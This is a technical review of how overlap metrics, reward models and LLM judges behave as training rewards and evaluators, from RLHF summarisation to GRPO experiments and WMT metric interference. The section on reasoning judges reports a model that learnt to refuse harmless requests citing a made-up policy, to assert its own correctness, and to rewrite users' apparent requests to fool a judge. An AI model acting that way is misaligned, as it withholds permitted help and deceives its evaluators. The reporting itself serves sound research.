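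It is less clear how far the result extends to other tasks. The summaries were no longer than 48 tokens, and about two-thirds of the posts were about personal relationships. A labeler can read such a post in a minute and check every statement in the summary against it. Labelers can't do that for a long report or a technical answer that needs expert knowledge, so they may reward text that merely looks right.

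The labelers had also learnt to judge summaries as the researchers did. This made the data more consistent, but it means the 61% and 70% win rates measure success by OpenAI's definition of a good summary. Other readers might give more weight to brevity.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide a partial check with outside raters. They trained new reward models on small subsets of the OpenAI comparisons and tested them against experts' ratings of news summaries. A reward model trained on 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons matched the experts better than ROUGE-1 on all four qualities tested:

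| Kendall's τ with expert ratings | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, random comparisons | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Reward model, low-agreement comparisons | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Consistency here means factual agreement with the article. The labelers' preferences evidently reflected something experts also value, even in a different kind of text. But the choice of comparisons mattered a great deal. A reward model trained on the comparisons that labelers disagreed about most did worse than ROUGE-1 on every quality. Gooding and Mansoor tested agreement on existing summaries, so their result doesn't show whether experts would also prefer summaries optimised against these reward models.

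The OpenAI experiment left out two baselines. Because of the cost, the team didn't spend an equal amount of labeler time on writing high-quality reference summaries and train a supervised model on them. Some of the feedback models' lead may therefore come from the money and care that went into the new data rather than from an advantage of preference comparisons over references. The team also tested ROUGE only by best-of-N selection. Training a summariser of the same size by reinforcement learning on ROUGE, with a drift penalty, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from the rest of the method.

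## Recent experiments that use word overlap as a reward

The poor results of 2016 to 2020 made overlap metrics look unsuitable as training rewards. In 2025, Chang and colleagues tried BLEU again with much stronger language models and better references. The resulting chatbots scored close to ones trained with a reward model. Two later studies also trained on word overlap and got weaker results.

### How often BLEU agrees with chatbot users

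Chang and colleagues first checked how often BLEU agrees with human preferences, using about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which a user had preferred one of two answers. The dataset has no reference answers, so they had language models write them. They counted BLEU as agreeing with the user when it gave the higher score to the answer the user had picked.

| Method | Agreement with users |
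|---|---|
| Choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The last figure comes from the paper's results section. Its introduction gives 75.6%, which would put BLEU closer to the larger reward model. With about 900 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so BLEU was at most slightly worse than the reward models. The average of BLEU and a reward model's score, with both put on the same scale, agreed with users more often than either did alone, which suggests that their errors partly differ.

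BLEU's agreement with the users' votes depended strongly on which model wrote the references. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72%. With one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it was 60.9%, lower than always choosing the longer answer would give. The votes date from 2023, so the best references came from models far stronger than most of the chatbots that users were comparing. In recent translation tests, by contrast, the best systems matched the human references in quality.

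A strong model can still write unsuitable references. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's references, which were 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored (Claude's were 1.6 times as long), agreement fell to 69.5%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched n-grams in long texts obscure the useful ones. The brevity penalty probably contributes too, because BLEU mostly measures length when references are this long. If two answers have equal precision and one is 10% longer, the longer answer's BLEU score is 16% higher when the reference is 1.6 times the length of the shorter answer, and 50% higher when the reference is 4.5 times as long.

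On a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. The same mathematical result can be written in many forms, and BLEU does not count an equivalent expression in different symbols as a match.

### Group relative policy optimisation

All three studies trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that became popular for teaching models to solve mathematics problems. The model writes a group of G outputs for the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the output is than the rest of its group:

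$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four outputs have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.24, their advantages are −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and 1.67. Training makes the fourth output more likely and the others less likely. Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the objective as

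$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here ρ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping limits the size of each step. If ε is 0.2, once a good output's probability has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the objective. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

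Only the comparison within a group matters, so low BLEU scores for open-ended answers do no harm. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. Scores of 0.150, 0.151, 0.152 and 0.157 would produce exactly the same advantages as the scores above. If a metric orders similar outputs almost at random, GRPO trains on that noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

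### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues assembled 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a public dataset that included reference answers. People wrote 45% of the references, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores and trained on them once, with eight outputs per prompt. For comparison, they ran GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and also fine-tuned models directly on the references.

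They tested the results on four chatbot benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. None of the runs had used this judge to provide the reward, so the evaluation did not reuse the training signal.

| Average benchmark score | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuned on references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuned on references, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
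| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

(Llama had a round of fine-tuning before the experiment because the raw model could barely hold a conversation.)

Using BLEU as the reward improved all three models. It was close behind the reward model on the larger Qwen model, further behind on the smaller one, and slightly ahead on Llama. A single pass of fine-tuning takes far fewer update steps than GRPO. When the researchers gave fine-tuning the same 1,250 steps (third row of the table, from the paper's appendix), it beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and roughly matched it on Llama. The references were evidently useful, but reinforcement learning on BLEU used them no better than fine-tuning did.

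The choice of prompts made a large difference. In a smaller experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts, the average was 45.3 with the prompts that had the lowest initial BLEU, 40.7 with randomly chosen prompts, and 33.4 with prompts that had high initial BLEU, slightly below the untrained model. The choice mattered less when the reward came from the reward model. Training on the prompts that the reward model scored lowest, instead of those that BLEU scored lowest, changed the average by only 0.1.

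The researchers also varied the references in the 1,000-prompt experiment. The trained model scored 42.9 with references from OpenAI's o4-mini and 42.4 with Claude's, but only 34.6 with Gemini's, almost no improvement. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens and the model could write at most 512 during training, so it often could not reach the length that BLEU rewarded. Across five reference writers, the correlation between BLEU's agreement with users and the trained model's score was 0.34. The researchers call this moderately strong, but five points are too few to establish any relation. The combination of BLEU and a reward model had agreed with users best, but training with it gave a score of 43.9, no better than training with either reward alone.

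### What people and a fact-checker made of the answers

Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not helped set up the task, compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They did not know which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two models are about equally good.

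However, these percentages count every tie in BLEU's favour. Both annotators expressed a clear preference on only 63 pairs, so at least 57 of their 240 judgments were ties. Another 96 were wins for the reward model, which leaves at most 87 wins for BLEU. If a tie counts as half a win, BLEU's win rate was at most 48%, and lower if there were more than 57 ties. That is still a good result for a formula that counts matching words, and with so few pairs, 48% would not be distinguishable from 50%.

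BLEU did better on factual accuracy, which the researchers measured with VeriScore, a tool that extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. Its score combines precision, the share of claims that the search results support, with a form of recall that rewards an answer for containing enough supported claims.

| VeriScore, Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | Reward model | BLEU |
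|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (history questions) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU model had the highest precision on all three sets. On FreshQA, search results supported 64% of its claims, compared with 56% for the reward-model version. A plausible reason is that BLEU can reward names, dates and figures that match a correct reference, while a reward model that sees no reference has to rely on what it learned in training.

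VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer is right overall, though. When asked about the world's oldest living person, the BLEU model named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and gave the wrong birthday. VeriScore still gave the answer credit for true but irrelevant claims, such as that Tanaka had lived through the Second World War.

### ROUGE against a small learned scorer

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, found much less value in overlap. (Liang and colleagues wrote an earlier draft of this study, and the first author of the BLEU paper worked on both.) They trained PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model, on 19,000 examples to predict an output's quality rating from 1 to 5, given a reference. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with PrefBERT, ROUGE-L, BERTScore or a 3-billion-parameter reward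 model as the reward.

The tasks called for answers averaging 185 words. GPT-4 rated the outputs on the full test set, and four of the researchers rated outputs for 150 prompts without seeing which model wrote them.

| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
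| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the models lower after training on ROUGE-L. The 1.5-billion-parameter version's rating fell more, from 3.21 to 2.62. Human raters scored the larger model slightly higher after ROUGE-L training than before, and only 0.05 below the PrefBERT model. That 0.05 gap is probably too small, because PrefBERT's overall human rating is given as 3.36, but the average of its ratings on the three datasets (3.5, 3.55 and 3.6) cannot be below 3.5. If the separate ratings are right, PrefBERT had a clear lead.

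Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L gave too weak a signal, since the reward rose by only 0.05 during training. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so small differences would not matter by themselves. More likely, ROUGE-L ranked the outputs for a prompt almost independently of their quality. The model trained with ROUGE-L often gave generic and somewhat repetitive answers, but they did not break down into fragments as the 2017 summaries had.

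The reward model failed more seriously. The model trained on it learnt to write until it reached the 1,024-token limit, and Liang and colleagues report that it broke the word limit in every prompt that set one. GPT-4 rated it highest of the trained models, but people rated it well below the ROUGE-L model. A developer who relied on GPT-4's ratings would have wrongly concluded that the reward model was a safer reward than ROUGE-L.

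Matching a reward model on long answers may also be a weak standard. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) benchmarked more than 20 reward models and found that they still judge long texts poorly.

### A second test of the BLEU reward

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used BLEU as a baseline for their own reward in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the references, and the 10,000 training prompts were a random sample. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks, most of them judged by GPT-4.1-mini, and are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

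| Average benchmark score | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuned on references | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Keyword and style reward | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

BLEU again produced large gains on the raw Qwen models, and comparison with a random reward shows that GRPO alone did not cause them. But BLEU did worse than both fine-tuning and the reward model on every model, and it slightly lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained.

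The best reward in the table also counts matching words, but only selected ones. A language model lists the key points that an answer should cover and picks keywords for each from the reference, about 15% of its text in total. For each key point, the reward compares the sequence of keywords in the reference, K, with the sequence in the output, K′:

$$\frac{\text{LCS}(K,K')}{\max(|K|,\,|K'|)}$$

LCS is the longest common subsequence, which ROUGE-L also uses. If the reference uses three keywords once each, an output that uses them once in the same order scores 3/3. A rambling output that repeats them for a total of nine keyword mentions scores at most 3/9. A second part of the reward runs small programs that check whether the output's length and formatting resemble the reference's.

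When Jiang and colleagues replaced the sequence comparison with the share of keywords present, the average for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 31.1 to 17.8 because the model learnt to write very long answers that mentioned everything. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes the same failure in a system that names the emotions in a video. The reward counted matches with a reference list of emotions, so the model listed more and more emotion words until the researchers added a length penalty. BLEU is less exposed to this problem because unmatched words lower its precision.

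Replacing the keywords with randomly chosen words lowered the average from 31.1 to 27.0, still above BLEU's 23.8. Removing the style checks lowered it to 28.3, but using one reference per prompt instead of three lowered it only to 30.7.

### Why the results differ

One explanation for BLEU's success is that the references already reflect human preferences. Models such as Claude and GPT-4o had been trained on preference data before they wrote references. Preference training makes high-reward text more likely, so an output that resembles a preference-trained model's answers is likely to have a high reward too. On this view, a model trained with a BLEU reward indirectly learns preferences that another developer paid to collect, so the method saves less money than it appears to.

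This fits the agreement study, where stronger models wrote more useful references. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the best training result came from the original references, nearly half of them written by people. Those references may have worked well because they were accurate, suitably short and well matched to the prompts.

The quality of the references compared with the output of the model being trained explains more. Fine-tuning on the references is a rough test of this, because it trains the model to imitate them directly. Fine-tuning improved all of Chang and colleagues' models, as did using BLEU as the reward. In Li and colleagues' experiment, where the references included casual Reddit posts and answers from an older OpenAI model, fine-tuning lowered the human rating from 3.21 to 1.93. A model can learn little from being rewarded for resembling such references, although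 PrefBERT provided a useful reward using the same texts.

A BLEU reward can lower a model's score even when the references are good. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GPT-4o-mini's answers raised its score, but training it with the BLEU reward lowered it. BLEU seems most useful for turning a raw model into one that gives relevant, properly formatted answers. Once a model can do that, the remaining differences between its outputs are often in reasoning or emphasis, which n-gram counts measure badly.

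Prompt selection probably explains some of the gap between the two BLEU experiments. Jiang and colleagues chose prompts at random, and in Chang and colleagues' tests, random prompts lowered BLEU's result by four to five points.

The LLM judges are another source of uncertainty. GPT-4.1-mini graded models that had learnt to imitate text from other OpenAI models, which wrote all the references in the 2026 study. If the judge favours that style, its scores overstate the benefit of both BLEU and fine-tuning. The small human comparison of BLEU with a reward model partly guards against this bias, but it used only one model and two annotators.

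Finally, the BLEU runs were all short. Chang and colleagues made a single pass over 5,000 prompts. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 prompts raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 44.1 to 45.9 with the reward model, but lowered it from 45.3 to 44.6 with BLEU. The difference is small and the added prompts were easier, but the result is consistent with BLEU's benefits running out early. Stiennon and colleagues found the peak for ROUGE by selecting outputs more and more strongly for it and asking people to judge them at each stage. None of these newer studies repeated that test with modern references, so they don't show how far a developer can optimise BLEU before the answers get worse.

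## Experiments in which one metric both trains and judges

When researchers train and evaluate a model with the same metric, they need a second measurement to tell whether the outputs improved. Several experiments have included one, and its results often conflicted with those of the training metric.

### A gold judge and its proxies

Gao and colleagues designed the experiment that much later work copies. They replaced human raters with a gold model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against the proxies, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning without a drift penalty.

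The proxy's score is the training reward, and the gold score stands in for new judgments by the original human raters. Because the gold labels contain no random error, any gap between the two scores comes from what the proxy failed to learn.

The gold score rose and then fell, as human ratings had in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, and Gao and colleagues found a formula for its path under each method. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model,

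$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

R is the gold score, with the starting model's average set to zero. The coefficient α measures how quickly quality improves as the model moves away from its starting point, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Each method has its own α and β. The reinforcement learning curve bends down more slowly because log d grows more slowly than d. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues think the formula probably doesn't hold very close to the starting model.

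Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the best place to stop:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score peaks at d = | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain is gone at d = | α/β | exp(α/β) |

If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 25, or roughly 200 billion samples, so in practice the compute needed for sampling limits the damage. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It also needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe under one method may be too high or needlessly low under the other.

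The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Ordinary noise in the proxy explains only part of the loss. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero, then the expected gold score of an output with proxy score p is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid p]=p\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

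When the noise varies as much as quality does, half of every gain in the proxy's score is a real gain in quality, and the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore connect noise with a lower α, and attribute most of β to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers always won in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

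Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the over-optimisation formula from reinforcement learning to models trained directly on preference pairs, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

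The gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they probably share more errors with each other than a reward model shares with a person. The experiment also leaves out cases where people choose outputs that only look good. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the formulas might no longer hold once models could.

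### Outputs that fool the gold judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-judge design with LLM judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored outputs from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 of these scored outputs.

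The researchers trained non-reasoning judges, which predict the score directly, and reasoning judges, which write out their thinking first. The reasoning judges learnt to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. The researchers then used GRPO to reward them for scores close to the gold judge's. Each judge supplied the reward for training three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the gold judge scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

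Training against the non-reasoning judges reproduced the pattern Gao and colleagues found. Most of the language models ended up with the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak gold score, but neither the 14-billion-parameter judge nor a drift penalty prevented the collapse.

With reasoning judges, the gold score also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Anyone looking only at the scores would have concluded that the method worked.

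The outputs, however, showed that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learnt to refuse harmless requests by citing a made-up policy against them, and to add text declaring its own response correct. The researchers read about 100 outputs and found this strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter it, without success.

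The same model then did very well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts, in which GPT-4.1 judges pairs of outputs. On creative writing, it won about 90% of comparisons against the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Arena-Hard-V2 score (%) | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
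| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 47.9 |

In the run behind the second row, the training judge compared outputs with each other instead of scoring them one at a time. The model learnt to add text that changed what the user seemed to have asked for, so that its own answer met the apparent requirements and its competitor's did not. GPT-4.1 tended to accept the added text as part of the request.

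The result is more troubling than the original gold-judge experiment, in which Gao and colleagues could detect over-optimisation by going back to the judge that had labelled the data. Here, the same check gave the wrong answer, and so did a popular benchmark. However, the two Qwen models trained in the same way did not do as well on Arena-Hard. And since OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the benchmark doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would also have failed.

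A judge's agreement with the gold judge on existing outputs was a poor predictor of what happened when that judge was used as a reward. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Final gold score of trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
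| Non-reasoning, 14B, with the gold judge's written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | High |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often but led to opposite results. The difference between them was whether they had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a judge trained on that reasoning picks up the gold judge's weaknesses, so text that wrongly gets a high score from one also gets a high score from the other. If so, "high" in the last column partly measures how closely the training judge copied the gold judge's mistakes.

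Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found another reason a more accurate judge can be a worse reward. They trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using judges that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Some judges gave a true-or-false verdict on each criterion, and others gave a rating from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings, but training on ratings produced the better model in seven of eight tests.

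Ties probably explain much of this, because ratings produced fewer of them and GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs that all receive the same reward. But many of the gains were small. The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, was also a larger model from the same family as the training judge, so some of the improvement may be in qualities that only this family of models rewards.

### Selecting translations with a metric

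A metric can distort evaluation without any training. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a translation system writes several candidates and a metric picks the one it scores best. No reference exists at that stage, so the other candidates take its place. With C for the set of candidates and m for the metric, the system outputs

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y'\in C}m(x,y,y')$$

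Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, who gave metric interference its name, tested MBR with 20 candidates per text from the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, a translation model. They compared it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The results for English–Chinese were as follows. (BLEURT, like COMET-22 and xCOMET, is a learned metric.)

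| Metric used to select | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 |
| COMET-22 | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |

Selecting translations with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48. According to earlier research cited by Pombal and colleagues, a COMET gain of this size would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time.

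Evaluating with a similar metric doesn't establish whether MBR improved the translations. xCOMET was not used to select any of them, but it shares much of its design and training data with COMET-22, and its score also rose, while the BLEURT score fell slightly. In the other three language directions tested, however, COMET-22 and BLEURT gave the same result on whether MBR had helped, even when one of them was used to select the translations.

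These figures suggest that COMET-22 exaggerates the gain, but they do not show that the translations got worse. Earlier studies found that people often prefer the output of MBR with learned metrics, and overlap metrics may score it unfairly low because of unusual wording. Selecting with BLEU did not even raise the BLEU score, presumably because a candidate that shares many words with the other candidates does not necessarily share more with the human reference.

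Scores for individual texts show that the distortion comes from selecting translations with COMET. When the researchers compared a much larger version of Tower with the smaller one, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of texts. When they compared COMET-selected translations with greedy ones, agreement dropped to about 63%, and on roughly a third of texts COMET rose while chrF fell. Similarly, at WMT24, a system that had selected its translations with COMET got higher COMET scores than its human ratings would have predicted.

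LLM judges had the same weakness. In Chinese–English translation, selecting outputs with Prometheus 2, an open LLM judge, raised the average Prometheus 2 rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. The selected translations also scored slightly better than the greedy ones on InstructScore, a second LLM judge, so checking with it would not have revealed the disagreement with COMET and chrF.

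Interference was weaker when the metric influenced the system less directly. Pombal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 translation examples out of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. Each of these metrics gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, which made it hard to tell which filter was best. But most metrics, both learned and overlap, scored models trained on filtered data above those trained on random data, leaving little doubt that filtering helped.

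### Correcting the scores

Pombal and colleagues proposed a correction called MintAdjust. It scores translations from systems that no metric has influenced, using COMET and several other metrics, and trains a regression model to predict the COMET score from the others. The predicted score then replaces the real one for a system that used COMET to select its output. If that system's COMET score is unusually high and its other scores are not, the predicted score is lower than the real one.

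The test used WMT24, where a Tower system that used COMET for minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics but not in the human rankings. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for comparisons that include this system.

| Metric | All opponents | Strong opponents only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET-22 | 0.828 | 0.678 |
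| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction helped a little against strong opponents and made no difference overall. One variant, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.866. It was the best of many variants, so the figure probably overstates how well the method works. The method also relies on other metrics, most of which suffer from some of the same interference.

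COMET did at least as well as the alternatives here, despite the interference. chrF, the metric least related to it, did far worse, so an outside metric also has to be accurate. At WMT25, however, chrF ranked systems better than COMET-22 did. Its usefulness as an outside check evidently varies from one set of systems to another.

### Judges related to the models they grade

An LLM judge may favour text that the same model generated, a bias known as self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could often tell their own text from other text, and that fine-tuning a model to recognise its own text better also made it favour that text more. Pombal and colleagues treat this bias as a case of metric interference, because the same model writes the text and scores it.

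A judge can be connected to the text it grades even if it didn't write it. Dawei Li and colleagues called one such connection "preference leakage" in a 2025 paper of that title. A language model writes training data for a second model, the student, and a judge related to the first model then grades the student. The judge and the first model can be the same model, one can be derived from the other, or they can belong to the same family. In all three cases, the researchers found that judges favoured students trained on data from related models. Jiang and colleagues' test of the BLEU reward had this structure, with GPT-4o-mini writing the references and GPT-4.1-mini grading most of the results.

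When a model judges a student trained on its outputs, a high score may reflect the judge's bias or how well the student learnt from its teacher. Comparing judges on the same outputs helps separate these explanations. Suppose students A and B learnt from different models, and both teachers judge the same comparisons. If A's teacher gives A a 60% win rate and B's teacher gives it 45%, quality can't explain the 15-point difference, because both judges saw the same texts. The comparison doesn't show which win rate is closer to the one people would give.

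### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

WMT25 is a large natural test, because its organisers ranked the translation systems first by automatic metrics and then by human ratings. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the first ranking, which for most languages combined scores from two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three learned metrics (MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi). Kocmi and colleagues warned that some entrants had optimised their systems for these metrics, and that combining several would only partly offset this because learned metrics tend to agree with each other.

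Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later judged. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the human results it was statistically level with the best entry in only two pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 pairs.

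The organisers think the training of Shy-hunyuan-MT may explain the difference. Its developers used GRPO with two rewards, one from xCOMET-XXL and the other from DeepSeek V3 as an LLM judge with a standard evaluation prompt. The automatic ranking used closely related metrics: a smaller version of xCOMET, and the same kind of prompt run on two other language models.

Four systems from English–Czech show how the different kinds of metric behaved. Higher is better in every column, including the negative MetricX scores.

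| English–Czech | xCOMET | CometKiwi | MetricX | GPT-4.1 | Command A | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 0.633 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 0.658 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| Claude 4 | 0.522 | 0.606 | −7.9 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 0.643 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 66.1 |

Both LLM judges ranked the four systems in the same order as people did, while all three learned metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Claude 4 last. Laniqo's developers had used MBR and automatic quality scores to choose among candidate translations, and xCOMET ranked their system above Gemini, although people rated it more than 20 points below Gemini. The contrast is unusually clear in these four systems, but Lavie and colleagues' comparison of results with and without metric-tuned systems shows a similar pattern.

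Interference doesn't explain every error. For English–Egyptian Arabic, people gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points out of 100 and Gemini 60.6. The three learned metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, ranked the two systems in the right order but still scored Shy-hunyuan-MT far too high, giving it 75.0 and Gemini 84.5. Many systems had translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and a metric will miss this mistake if its input doesn't specify the dialect.

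A system optimised for metrics can still be good even if its scores are inflated. Human evaluators ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT best among small open-weight systems in 10 language pairs. The automatic ranking was wrong mainly about how the system compared with much larger models.

Such errors can also affect which systems people evaluate. The organisers could not have people judge every entry, so they used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair. A system that had not been tuned for the metrics could lose its place to one that had, and human raters would have no chance to correct the mistake.

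### Which remedies have evidence

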